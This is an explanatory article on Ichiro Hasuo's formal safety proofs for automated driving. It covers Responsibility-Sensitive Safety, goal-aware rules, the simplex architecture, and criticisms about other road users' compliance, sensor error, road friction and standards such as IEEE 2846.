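# Limits and criticisms of Ichiro Hasuo's formal safety proofs for automated driving

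## What Hasuo's safety proofs guarantee and what they assume

Ichiro Hasuo is a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Informatics who works on mathematical proofs that automated cars do not collide. He builds on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a method that researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye published in 2017. RSS expresses driving rules as formulas, with a proof that no collision happens as long as all road users follow them. From 2016 to 2024 Hasuo directed a research project funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency. According to the agency's summary, *Accelerating social acceptance of self-driving technology*, he and his coauthors gave RSS a formal logic and extended it from simple car-following to manoeuvres such as an emergency stop beside the road.

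Like all proofs, Hasuo's apply only where their premises hold. Most of the published criticism is about whether real roads satisfy those premises, and much of it is about RSS in general rather than his extensions.

### The case for proof over statistics

Carmakers mostly argue for safety from accident statistics and simulated tests. In his 2023 slides, *Proving Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles*, Hasuo asks whether either gives a strong enough guarantee and whether anyone can explain that guarantee. A figure such as 9.1 crashes per million miles doesn't explain why the next mile should be safe. For tests, he sees no obvious way to decide how many scenarios are enough.

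A proof is a chain of steps from written premises, so an outsider can check each step and dispute each premise. For this reason, Hasuo and colleagues value proofs as a "communication medium" in public argument about safety (Eberhart, Dubut et al., 2023, *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*).

Proofs also cover rare events that tests can miss. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, again including Hasuo, 2023) studies a car that turns right across the path of an oncoming car. The team computed a condition on the two cars' positions and speeds under which the turning car can brake to a stop without a collision, whether the oncoming car speeds up, slows down or holds its speed. They then simulated 2,916 starting states with eight behaviours of the oncoming car for each, a total of 23,328 runs. The 2,296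 states that met the condition produced no collisions. Of the 620 that failed it, 558 produced a collision in at least one of the eight runs, and the number of runs that ended in a collision varied greatly from state to state. A tester who samples behaviours may therefore never try the one that causes a crash. The proof accounts for that behaviour because it uses bounds on the fastest and slowest possible motion of the oncoming car, which cover everything between them.

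The simulation is good evidence that the derivation is correct, but weaker evidence about safety on real roads, because both the simulation and the proof assume that the oncoming car brakes when it detects the turning car in its path.

Hasuo's largest claim concerns the public use of RSS rules, which he calls "mathematical traffic laws". An RSS rule refers to positions, speeds and braking rates but not to any make of car, so a regulator could publish it with its proof attached. He expects many parties to use the rules because the proofs, though hard to find, are easy to check. A standards body could require compliance before a car goes on sale, an insurer could charge compliant cars less, and investigators would know after a collision that somebody had broken a rule. A proved rule also stays proved, so the stock of rules can only grow. The National Institute of Informatics' press release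 for the work, *A New Method for Mathematically Proving the Safety of Automated Driving Vehicles* (2022), presents proof as the "ultimate form" of safety guarantee.

### A rule for following another car

An RSS rule applies to one driving scenario and has two parts. The RSS condition is a test of present positions and speeds. The proper response is a control strategy, such as braking at a set rate, that avoids a collision if the car starts it while the condition is true. Hasuo's slides describe a true condition as "You can still escape". Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, stresses that the condition may mention only present values, because a car can check those immediately.

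No such rule can work without some limit on what others do. If the cars on every side of a vehicle close in on it, nothing its controller does will prevent a crash. RSS draws its limits from five informal duties, the responsibility principles:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you, not something you take.
4. Take care where you cannot see far.
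5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

For each scenario, whoever writes the proof turns the relevant duties into exact assumptions about the other vehicles. The subject vehicle, the car whose safety is at issue, must respect the same duties so that others can rely on it. Hasuo concedes that the subject vehicle's compliance with these duties is not a theorem in the strict sense, because nobody has defined them formally.

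The standard example, which Hasuo takes from Mobileye, has two cars in one lane. The rear car is the subject vehicle, with speed v_r, and the front car has speed v_f. The proof derives the minimum gap between them by adding up distances in the worst case.

The front car brakes as hard as it can, at rate b_max, and stops after v_f²/(2 b_max). The rear car needs up to ρ seconds to respond. During that time it might, at worst, still be accelerating at its maximum rate a_max. It then covers v_r ρ + a_max ρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + a_max ρ. From there it brakes at b_min, the hardest rate that is still comfortable, and needs another (v_r + a_max ρ)²/(2 b_min) to stop. The gap has to exceed the rear car's total minus the front car's:

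d = max(0, v_r ρ + a_max ρ²/2 + (v_r + a_max ρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max))

The "max" is there because the difference can be negative when the front car is much faster, and a gap cannot be. (The model treats the cars as points without length.)

This calculation compares only where the cars stop, but they also cannot collide before then, because b_min is smaller than b_max. The front car slows faster than the rear car, so the gap may widen at first, but once it starts shrinking, it keeps shrinking until the rear car stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end, and if the initial gap is larger than d, the cars don't touch at either point.

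Hasuo gives ρ = 0.3 s, a_max = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s² as sample values. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car covers 6.09 m before it brakes, reaching 20.6 m/s, and then 53.05 m while braking. The front car covers 25 m. The required gap is 6.09 + 53.05 − 25, or about 34.1 m.

The result is only as reliable as its four constants, whose values depend on traffic law, local custom and the vehicle. If the front car stopped instantly, its 25 m braking distance would drop out of the calculation and the safe gap would be 59.1 m. Hasuo explicitly excludes such cases, giving the example of a front car struck by a comet, and argues that the rear car would not be responsible for the resulting crash.

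### What is proved and what is assumed

The 34.1 m result is one instance of the conditional safety lemma, that there is no collision if all vehicles follow the RSS rules. The rule-compliance assumption, that vehicles do follow those rules, is separate, and no one proves it. Haydon and colleagues state both but work only on proving the lemma.

The proof is possible only because of this split. Proving the safety of real traffic outright would require a mathematical model of the sensors, planning software and brakes of every car near enough to matter. Hasuo's slides state that "Full safety proofs are infeasible" because white-box models, which describe how a vehicle works inside, do not exist, and because the final safety claim lies too many steps away. RSS leaves out the inside of the vehicle. The car-following proof uses two positions, two speeds and four constants. It needs only the assumption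 that the rear car brakes at b_min within ρ seconds, and does not model how the car measures the gap or what its software does with the measurement.

The admission on the slides seems to conflict with some sentences in the papers. Haydon and colleagues write that "logical proofs never go wrong", and Eberhart and colleagues that "controllers backed by logical proofs never go wrong". The first claim is fair, since a valid derivation stays valid whatever happens on the road. The second is stronger than the lemma supports, because a controller with a flawless proof can still crash if the front car brakes harder than b_max, or if a sensor reports a distance of 40 m when it is really 30 m. This is probably loose wording rather than a different view, because Eberhart and colleagues also list explicit assumptions as a merit of proofs.

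Hasuo himself says it is unrealistic to expect RSS to eliminate traffic accidents, because other vehicles, especially those with human drivers, may break the rules. *Mathematically Verifying the Safety of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), an article on his work in his institute's magazine, NII Today, includes the same caveat.

Hasuo's group maintains that the assumption is realistic. Haydon and colleagues argue that RSS rules are simple enough to write into contracts and standards, that engineers can build automated cars to enforce them, and that pedestrians have to do very little to comply (not jump onto a highway, for instance). Whether human drivers comply is disputed.

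To extend single rules to a whole journey, Hasuo also proves that a car has no collision if, at every moment, either some RSS condition on its list holds or the car is carrying out a proper response that it began while the matching condition held. The proof takes a few lines, but meeting its premise is much harder because the list must contain a usable rule for every moment of the drive.

### Goal-aware RSS

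An automated car can avoid every collision and still fail to reach its goal. Suppose it needs to stop on the shoulder, perhaps because its driver is not ready to take over, but must first cross another lane, and there is traffic in both lanes. If it only keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, it may get stuck in its lane and miss the stopping place. *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced goal-aware RSS (GA-RSS), whose rules guarantee both reaching a goal and avoiding collisions.

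Such rules involve several manoeuvres in a row, and pen-and-paper proofs become long and error-prone. The group wrote a logic for the purpose, differential Floyd–Hoare logic or dFHL. It adapts a logic that computer scientists have used since the 1960s to prove programs correct, and adds differential equations to describe motion. Its statements have the form

{A} α {B} : S

which means: if A is true when the car starts the control program α, then α comes to an end, B is true at that point, and S is true all the way through. In the pull-over scenario B is "standing still at the chosen spot on the shoulder" and S is "at a safe RSS distance from the other cars". The program α is the proper response. A is the RSS condition, and it is the unknown that the method has to find.

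The logic lets an engineer prove a long manoeuvre in pieces. If α leads from A to B, and β leads from B to C, then α followed by β leads from A to C. So the engineer cuts the scenario into subscenarios and works backwards from the goal. Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa (2024), in *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement*, set out the formulas for the plan in which the car merges between two others in the middle lane:

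- **Stopping on the shoulder.** The car must have at least v²/(2 b_min) of road left before the target. At 20 m/s and 4 m/s² that is 50 m.
- **Moving from the middle lane to the shoulder.** This step has to finish with the stopping distance still available, so its own starting condition includes that distance. The car must also be no faster than the vehicle ahead and at least the RSS distance behind it.
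- **Moving from the outer lane to the middle lane.** For a time the car straddles two lanes, and it must keep the RSS distance from the vehicle ahead in each.
- **Getting ready to merge.** The car adjusts its speed until it matches the vehicle it will follow and has a safe gap both in front and behind.

The starting condition of that last item, which comes first on the road, includes the requirements of all the others. Merging behind both cars is another plan with its own starting condition, and each plan has variants. The finished RSS condition is that at least one plan's starting condition is true, and the proper response is to carry out a plan whose condition is true. In one of the simulations on Hasuo's slides, a car without any safeguard cut in dangerously. With the original RSS rule, the same car never reached the shoulder. With the GA-RSS rule, it braked, merged behind the other vehicle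 and stopped where it should. This simulation demonstrates the rule on a chosen case and does not measure how often it succeeds.

The GA-RSS rule for pulling over covers a longer plan than the car-following rule and needs a stronger assumption. The car-following rule allows for the front car braking at any moment, at a rate of up to b_max, while the pull-over rule assumes that the other vehicles hold a constant speed throughout, as both Kobayashi and colleagues and Eberhart and colleagues state.

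### Proving a car safe around an unproved controller

The software that normally drives an automated car is far too complex for a proof of this kind, particularly where it uses machine learning. Hasuo therefore uses the simplex architecture, an older design from control engineering with three parts. The advanced controller, which is complex and unproved, drives most of the time. The baseline controller is simple and only carries out proper responses. A decision module monitors the RSS condition, switches to the baseline controller when the condition is about to fail, and switches back once the condition holds with some margin.

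The safety argument has two cases. While the advanced controller drives, the RSS condition is true, which implies that there is no collision at that moment. The baseline controller takes over before the condition fails, so the conditional safety lemma covers what follows. Neither case depends on how the advanced controller picks its actions, so that controller can be a neural network that nobody understands, provided that the decision module has correct positions and speeds and that the brakes respond.

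Much of the safety guarantee depends on the decision module switching to the baseline controller in time. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that the original GA-RSS method did not cover the decision module's correctness, and they filled this gap for parts of the pull-over scenario. A computer makes decisions in cycles, so checking only the present moment would come too late. For the final stop, they derived a test that makes the baseline controller take over if two more cycles of full acceleration could leave the car too little room to stop.

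Eberhart and colleagues proved a more general result and used it to relax the premise that other vehicles keep a constant speed. Their design stacks two baseline controllers. The upper one follows the GA-RSS rule to reach the shoulder. If another vehicle changes speed, the lower one takes over with the original collision-avoidance rule, and the car is no longer guaranteed to reach the shoulder. The weaker guarantee that remains assumes that no one runs into the car from behind. The proof also relies on a minor assumption that the advanced controller never skips a lane.

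They tested the design in simulation, using a prototype planner from Mazda as the advanced controller. No run ended in a collision, and the car reached its stopping place in every run where the other vehicles did not brake. In one run where another vehicle did brake, the car interrupted its plan to accelerate and merge, slowed in its own lane, and completed the plan once the other vehicle stopped braking. In another run, the braking lasted longer, and the car instead merged behind the neighbouring vehicle and still stopped at the intended place.

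## Whether the rules assume reasonable behaviour from other road users

The conditional safety lemma applies only to traffic where everyone follows the RSS rules, but a carmaker controls only its own vehicles. Suppose the subject vehicle is driving at 20 m/s in a clear lane, and a driver from the next lane swerves in 10 m ahead of it at the same speed and brakes hard. The car-following rule requires a gap of about 34 m, so the RSS condition is false as soon as the other car arrives, and the lemma no longer applies. The subject vehicle may still stop in time if it brakes harder than the proof assumes. If it doesn't, the other driver is at fault for cutting in recklessly and the subject vehicle is blameless, but its passengers may still be hurt.

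The most serious criticism of the approach is that its proofs can show that a car did nothing wrong without showing that the people inside it are safe. This applies to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in general and to Hasuo's extensions, which keep RSS's lemma and its premise that other road users behave reasonably.

Hasuo accepts the distinction and counts it as an advantage. He concedes that zero accidents is an unrealistic aim, but argues that RSS is still useful after a crash because whoever failed to respect the responsibility principles is liable, so a vehicle that respects them is not responsible. He offers this as a solution to manufacturers' uncertainty about how far their liability for automated cars extends, which may keep them out of the business. A clear answer would help manufacturers, insurers and courts much more than it would help passengers.

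The argument about blame is also less rigorous than the one about collisions. Hasuo's "responsibility theorem" for car-following reasons that a car that never collides fulfils the duties not to hit the car in front and to avoid avoidable crashes, and that the other three duties do not arise when one car follows another in a single lane. He defends this informal argument as useful for explaining a car's conduct to the public and for assigning liability. The argument is convincing for a single lane, but a merge would need a much longer one, because someone would first have to define a reckless cut-in.

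### The dispute over "provably safe" cars

People debated this issue on the web forum LessWrong in 2024, but they discussed RSS and nobody addressed Hasuo's extensions. David Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, used driving as an example of how proofs could be useful for AI systems in the physical world. He proposed a car with a verified operating-system kernel, RSS rules to constrain its driving, and ordinary reliability analysis for its sensors. In the first version of his post, he wrote that if other cars follow the law, such cars "will only have accidents if their sensors are incorrect".

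One reader called this a total misrepresentation, objecting that RSS does not mention pedestrians, that its definitions are badly oversimplified, and that its rules do not model most driving behaviour or most causes of trouble on the road. The remark about pedestrians was wrong. Another participant pointed out that Mobileye's web page on RSS discusses children near a school, and Manheim cited the original RSS paper, which requires a car on a residential street to be able to brake without coming within 50 cm of a pedestrian. The critic then made the better objection that the paper's protection of pedestrians depends on them also behaving as RSS assumes, which real pedestrians often do not.

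Manheim replied that he had only meant accidents that the car causes. He argued that people call a defensive driver safe even though someone else could still crash into them, and that no road user could meet a demand for no harm at all. The critic answered that the post used the word "have", not "cause". Manheim changed the word and added a list of exclusions, including pedestrians who jump out where there is no crossing, other illegal acts, and meteors.

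The edits amount to conceding the main point about the original sentence, but they leave open whether a car that never causes an accident should be called safe. Manheim's definition works as a standard of conduct, the same one people apply to human drivers. It is a poor guide to how often passengers will be hurt, because that also depends on how often others misbehave. The critic doubted even the narrower claim, because a car could comply and still drive recklessly among pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong. For instance, a car that assumes nobody steps off the pavement faster than walking pace may go too fast to stop for a running child.

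In the same discussion, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objected more generally that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because dogs, toddlers, deer and riders of newly invented vehicles all move in ways that a designer cannot list in advance. He suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. Manheim agreed with the general claim, but not that it defeats his narrower one, and retitled his post accordingly.

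The complaint about wording doesn't apply to Hasuo's lemma, which has the form "if all vehicles comply" from the start. The complaint about pedestrians applies more to his work, because the car-following, pull-over and intersection rules his group has worked through involve only vehicles. Haydon and colleagues list an extension of RSS to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, but it was developed by others and they have not yet integrated it with their own work.

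### Ambiguities in the responsibility principles

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), two computer scientists at Oregon State University, examine the informal duties of RSS by translating them into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. They represent the future as a branching tree, where each action a car can take leaves some branches open and closes others. A car "sees to it" that a statement is true if the statement holds on every branch its action leaves open. The car ought to do this if every optimal action has that effect. An action is optimal if no alternative is better regardless of what the other road users do.

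Even the rule "do not hit the car in front" can be read in two ways. The stricter reading requires the car to ensure that no such collision happens. Hardly any action can ensure this over a long stretch of driving, because other road users may do anything, so the car would constantly breach its duty. The weaker reading requires only that the car not deliberately cause a collision, and any optimal action that leaves a collision-free future possible satisfies it. A car can always meet this duty, but it protects passengers far less. Hasuo's car-following rule satisfies the stricter reading only because it assumes a limit on how hard the front car may brake.

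Shea-Blymyer and Abbas had to amend the duty "Right of way is given, not taken", because it holds even if nobody ever gives way and traffic stands still. They added a duty on the whole group of cars to let somebody go. They also found that an obvious formal version of the original duty obliges a car that unavoidably slides into a junction on a wet road to make everyone else give way, which is outside its control. They replaced that version with a duty not to proceed unless others have granted the right of way. They left out two of the five duties, about limited visibility and about avoiding a crash without causing another, as too vague to formalise.

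RSS is also ambiguous about how pushy an automated car should be. In the original RSS paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-Driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) reject the idea that a car should change lanes only when no one else has to adjust, since such a car would block traffic. In the first version of their analysis, *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) read this as an obligation not to hold out for a perfect gap. A year later, they read it as a permission. The difference affects whether other drivers should expect an automated car to push in.

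In their most damaging result, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS lets a car facilitate accidents between other vehicles. RSS requires a car to avoid its own collisions with other vehicles, but not collisions between two other vehicles. They give the example of a car that brakes repeatedly, so that the car behind it brakes too and a third car runs into the second. In their logic, RSS allows a car not to refrain from facilitating such an accident, and by a theorem of the logic, not refraining from something is the same as doing it.

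The formal step is valid, but it applies to a car whose action guarantees the accident. In the braking example, the car only makes the accident more likely, because the third driver could have kept a longer distance. The duty most relevant to the problem, to avoid a crash without causing another, is also one of the two that were not formalised. The example is still a good objection without the logic, and it also applies to Hasuo's pull-over proof, which counts only collisions that involve the subject vehicle.

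The other ambiguities affect his proofs less. Each of his rules is a set of formulas for one scenario, and the lemma follows from those formulas however anyone interprets the duties behind them. The ambiguities matter before the proof, when the person writing it decides what to assume about other vehicles, and after it, when somebody has to assign blame. Hasuo lists a finer formalisation of the duties as future work. He expects it to differ between cities, countryside and highways and between driving cultures, and to account for what drivers know about each other's intentions, for example from a blinking turn signal.

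### Whether anyone can hold other drivers to the rules

Haydon and colleagues answer doubts about the rule-compliance assumption by citing contracts, standards and safety architectures for vehicles, and law and social pressure for pedestrians. But a safety architecture can enforce rules only on the vehicle that carries it. If half of all cars had one, spread evenly through traffic, all three other vehicles in the pull-over scenario would have one only an eighth of the time. Standards for new automated cars likewise apply only to those cars. The reply covers automated cars and pedestrians fairly well but barely covers people driving ordinary cars. Traffic law applies to these drivers, but it does not contain the RSS formulas, and people break it.

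Some of the proofs need much less than full compliance from other road users. In the car-following scenario, the proof holds as long as the front car does not slow down faster than b_max. The front driver can be drunk, distracted or malicious, and does not have to know any rule or keep any distance. Tyre grip limits braking, so a cautious choice of b_max makes the assumption nearly safe, apart from cases such as the front car hitting a wall. The intersection rule assumes more, because the oncoming driver has to brake on detecting the turning car, and the pull-over rule assumes the most. The criticism that the rules assume reasonable behaviour is therefore weak for the simplest rule and stronger for more ambitious ones.

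### The constant-speed assumption

The pull-over rule assumes that other drivers hold a constant speed, which is unrealistic because drivers seldom do so exactly, especially when someone is merging in front of them. Eberhart and colleagues proved two guarantees for their design that uses the collision-avoidance rule as a fallback.

The strong guarantee is that if all other vehicles keep constant speeds within the legal limits, the car stops at the chosen spot on the shoulder and always keeps the RSS distance from vehicles ahead on the way. The weak guarantee allows the other vehicles to change speed, but it covers only the RSS distance from vehicles ahead and assumes that nobody runs into the car from behind.

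Hasuo's group justifies this last assumption by noting that the subject vehicle would not be responsible for such a collision anyway. So one of the group's own proofs has the gap between blame and safety. The fallback works by braking, and a car that brakes in moving traffic depends on the driver behind it to avoid a collision.

The formula for this assumption is also stricter than its description in words. It requires every vehicle behind the car in its lane to keep the full RSS distance at all times. With Hasuo's sample values and both cars at 20 m/s, that distance is again about 34 m. A driver who follows at 20 m, one second behind, breaks the assumption even if no collision occurs. The weak guarantee also still requires other vehicles to stay between the minimum and maximum legal speeds, so as printed it does not cover a car ahead that brakes to a halt on a road with a minimum speed.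 The car-following proof handles a front car that stops, so that condition could probably be dropped.

The strong guarantee has two further limits. The car follows the GA-RSS rule only while the acceleration of every other vehicle is exactly zero. Taken literally, this means the fallback would control the car most of the time on a real road, so a practical version would need a tolerance and a new proof. In the complete design, control can also pass back from the fallback to the GA-RSS controller and from there to the advanced controller. The proof for this design shows that if the manoeuvre ends, it ends at the goal, but it does not rule out endless switching between the controllers. The paper describes two remedies, a cap on the number of switches and a timer.

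In both simulated runs described in detail, the subject vehicle starts at 14 m/s and the three others at 10 m/s. The vehicle that starts 30 m ahead brakes at 3 m/s² while the subject vehicle accelerates to merge.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the stopping place | 180 m | 120 m |
| Duration of the braking | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| Speed of the braking vehicle afterwards | 8.5 m/s | 4 m/s |
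| What the subject vehicle did | Braked in its lane, then merged in front of its neighbour as first planned | Braked in its lane, then merged behind its neighbour |
| Outcome | Stopped at the intended place | Stopped at the intended place |

(The speeds after braking follow from the stated rates and times. For the first run the paper also gives a later end to the braking, 3.5 s into the simulation, which looks like a slip.)

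These runs show that the fallback can work, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it does. Eberhart and colleagues saw no collisions but do not give the total number of runs. They varied the stopping place, the starting positions and speeds, and whether and when other vehicles braked. They do not mention runs with a tailgating driver or a reckless cut-in, the cases the critics worry about.

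### Who decides what is reasonably foreseeable

Every rule has to separate behaviour that the car must be ready for from behaviour that it may ignore. IEEE, a professional body for engineers that issues technical standards, addressed this in IEEE 2846, published in April 2022. Hasuo singles out the work towards this standard as a notable use of RSS, though the standard is not specific to RSS. *Overview of IEEE 2846* (IEEE, 2022), a presentation of the final draft, defines "reasonably foreseeable" as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition covers a driver who runs a red light but not Hasuo's comet.

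For each type of road user in common scenarios, the standard lists the quantities that a safety model must put limits on. The model has to assume a maximum braking rate for a vehicle ahead, and a maximum acceleration, a minimum braking rate and a longest response time for a vehicle behind. This is more detailed than the assumption that nobody hits the car from behind, and it suggests how Hasuo's group might refine theirs. In the intersection scenarios other road users may violate the right of way, and the pedestrian scenario includes people who cross against the signal. The overview also lists the ability to consider human violations of traffic rules among the attributes of a good model, and a proof that assumes compliance would not meet that criterion.

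However, the overview expresses these limits as symbols, without numerical values. At the time, IEEE knew of only two regulations that gave values. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping treats braking by the system at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and a German regulation lets a car assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Replacing Hasuo's sample value of 8 m/s² with the German figure would add about 5 m to the 34 m gap.

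IEEE has since issued a recommended practice, 3321 (IEEE, 2024), on how to choose the numbers for a given scenario and validate them. The standard itself remains active, according to IEEE's catalogue, and an amendment, 2846a, adds lane changes and further types of road user. IEEE was selling the amendment as an approved draft in May 2026, with formal publication due that summer, according to its *ADS Behavioral Safety Status Report* (IEEE, 2026). IEEE's working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system in all scenarios.

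Choosing these values means deciding how much risk to accept on behalf of people who have no say in the car's design, and measurements can inform that decision but not settle it. IEEE's working group reviewed 30 technical documents on how road users move. For pedestrians, it found speeds from an average of 1.5 m/s on a crossing without signals to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction. A car that allows for 12.4 m/s will have to drive very slowly past every pavement, while one that allows for only 1.5 m/s will sometimes hit a running child and still count as blameless.

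Manufacturers are badly placed to make that choice alone, because a maker that assumes other drivers will brake more gently can let its cars follow more closely, and the same assumption shifts the blame for a resulting crash onto the driver in front. A public regulator should therefore set the values, as Germany's did for braking. It should use measurements of local traffic and leave manufacturers free to be more cautious. Hasuo's method would suit this well, because his formulas keep the constants as parameters, so a regulator could change a value without anyone redoing the proof.

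## Sensor errors, vehicle faults and driving situations without a rule

A regulator can fix the constants in an RSS condition, but the car has to measure positions and speeds itself. In the car-following example, both cars drive at 20 m/s and the required gap is about 34.1 m. Suppose the front car is actually driving at 19 m/s, but the subject vehicle's sensors measure 20 m/s. The required gap is then 36.6 m, because a slower car stops in a shorter distance. A gap of 35 m would pass the car's check but be too short. If the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows for, the subject vehicle can hit it at about 3.5 m/s (13 km/h), even though it obeyed the rule according to its measurements.

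The conditional safety lemma remains true in this case because it covers only states in which the RSS condition really holds, and here it did not. Hasuo acknowledged the problem in 2022, named neural networks as a big source of such errors, and pointed to two lines of work on it.

### Building sensor error into the rule

*Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, including Hasuo, 2021) is the more general of the two. It starts from a controller that is safe if its sensors are perfect, and distinguishes the state the controller perceives from the true state of the system. The controller chooses its action based on the perceived state, but the action affects the true one. For each perceived state, the developer specifies the set of possible true states. Software then rewrites the controller so that it takes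 only actions that are safe in all of them.

Their worked example is a pool heater, not a car. The heater must keep the water between 30°C and 40°C, but its thermometer can be wrong by up to 3°C. If the water is at 32°C and the thermometer reads 29°C, the original controller may heat the water by 11 degrees, aiming for 40°C but reaching 43°C. Given the same reading, the rewritten controller assumes the water could be anywhere from 26°C to 32°C and heats it by 4 to 8 degrees, which keeps it within the limits across that range.

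The method also shows how accurate the sensor must be. For a variant of the heater, the more cautious way of rewriting the controller tolerates errors of up to 2°C. A second way, which may use heating where the original controller would make only a small adjustment, tolerates errors of up to 5°C. With larger errors, no action is safe because the possible temperatures span more than the permitted ten degrees, so the developer has to buy a better sensor or relax the requirement. A carmaker may find this sensor specification more useful than the proof itself.

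The same reasoning works for car-following. If the measured gap can be wrong by 1 m and the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the subject vehicle has to measure a gap of at least 37.6 m instead of 34.1 m. The guarantee holds only if the true state lies inside the developer's set, which is another unproved premise. Kobayashi and colleagues also assume that errors do not build up over time. Their method handles only motion in discrete steps, while Hasuo's logic for GA-RSS describes continuous motion.

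Nobody can state a maximum error for a neural network that finds vehicles in camera images, so PURSS (perceptual uncertainty-aware RSS) uses confidence levels (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, in *PURSS*). The perception system passes on a set of states that are credible at a chosen level (Czarnecki, in the talk *Uncertainty-Centric Assurance of ML-Based Perception*), and the car has to be safe in all of them. Suppose the front car's measured speed is 20 m/s with a standard error of 1 m/s. At 68% confidence the true speed is between 19 and 21 m/s, and the required gap is 36.6 m. At 95% the range is 18 to 22 m/s and the gap is 38.9 m.

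Even with a 95% range, the front car is slower than the lower limit in about one measurement in forty. With ten independent measurements a second, that happens every four seconds on average. Few of these errors matter, because the front car would also have to brake hard at the wrong moment to cause a crash, and the automated car can average over several measurements. But a network that misjudges a vehicle in one image will often misjudge it in the next, and then averaging helps little.

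Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that, under RSS, there is always some probability that a run of bad measurements will cause a crash. Reducing that probability to around one failure in a billion hours may be impracticable, because a car has so little time to collect data before it must react. This applies equally to Hasuo's rules, which use the same kind of measured values.

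One response is to include the risk explicitly in the rule. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, extend RSS with a limit on the probability that the car keeps less than the distance truly required. Koopman and colleagues avoid using probabilities in the RSS formulas because this could lose much of the benefit of having a proof. Their concern is reasonable, but a proof that relies on a 95% confidence set already involves a probability, and it is better to state it.

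### Objects that the car never detects

All of these methods widen the range of values for objects the car has detected. If the perception system misses a pedestrian altogether, there is no position or speed to widen. A developer could include an undetected pedestrian among the possible true states, but if this applied to every stretch of road that looks empty, no forward movement would count as safe. To apply it only where detection is doubtful, the car would need a way to identify those places.

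The fourth responsibility principle, to be careful where visibility is limited, helps protect a child behind a parked van because the car can work out which area the van hides. It doesn't help when the network mistakes a person in plain view for part of the background.

The problem also limits attempts to measure how dangerous perception errors are. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a method, related to PURSS and also led by Salay, that compares the worst harm that could follow from the car's actions given what it perceived with the worst that could follow given a correct picture of the scene. The difference is zero for a pedestrian the car classifies correctly. Salay's team had applied the method to confusions between types of road user, but had left objects whose existence is uncertain for future work.

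Hasuo suggests using the confidence scores that networks produce and looking for inconsistencies between different kinds of sensor data. Comparing sensor data is more promising for missed objects, since a laser scanner may register an obstacle that the camera software does not recognise. But it cannot give a bound, because a pedestrian whom every sensor misses causes no inconsistency.

### Roads, tyres and brakes

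Even with perfect perception, the subject vehicle must be able to brake as hard as the rule assumes. If the road lets it brake at only 3 m/s² while the front car still brakes at 8 m/s², the required gap at 20 m/s rises from 34.1 m to 51.8 m. Koopman and colleagues describe how such a difference can happen on one road, with the front car braking on a cleared track in the snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. Worn or overheated brakes, a downhill slope or a tight bend can also weaken the subject vehicle's braking.

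Hasuo's sample braking rate for the rear car, 4 m/s², leaves some reserve because it represents comfortable braking. It needs a friction coefficient of only about 0.4, which a dry road easily provides but an icy one does not. The GA-RSS rule for pulling over uses the same rate. If the car could brake at only 3 m/s², its final stop from 20 m/s would take 67 m instead of 50 m, and it would overshoot its place on the shoulder.

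Choosing the constants for the worst road would solve the problem in theory, but it could require very large gaps between cars. Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap for two cars at 25 m/s with different braking abilities and got results from 1.4 m to 727 m. The largest is for a rear car on ice behind a front car with excellent grip.

They propose dividing the conditions in which a car operates into many small regions, such as dry flat roads or icy hills, each with its own limits and its own proof. The car estimates which region it is in and applies the matching rule. Each proof holds without qualification inside its region, and the uncertainty is about whether the car has picked the right region. This would suit Hasuo's formulas, whose constants are easy to replace. But he treats the constants as fixed throughout a scenario, so a car that meets a patch of ice while braking leaves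 the region where its proof is valid.

Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work by Koopman and colleagues and employed one of them, so they are not hostile critics. They also found a case that the original distance formula misses. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the front car can brake at only 3 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² after its usual 0.3 s response time. The rear car would stop in a shorter distance, so the formula requires no gap. But the rear car first gets about 1.35 m closer, so cars that started 1 m apart would collide. Hasuo's proof excludes this case because it requires the rear car's braking rate (b_min) to be smaller than the front car's (b_max). The case could recur if a carmaker tried to shorten gaps by estimating how hard each vehicle ahead can brake.

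### The Hachioji bus crash

Automated vehicles can also have faults that no driving rule covers. On 29 August 2025, an automated bus on trial in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, was travelling at about 20 km/h when it suddenly turned left and hit a roadside tree at about 10 km/h. Three of the 15 people on board had minor injuries. The bus model had been approved for driverless operation, but a driver was on board for this trial. The crash shows the kind of fault that Hasuo's rules leave out, but it is not evidence against them, because the official account, Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *八王子市（高尾地区）における自動運転バスの衝突事故* (2025), does not connect the bus with RSS.

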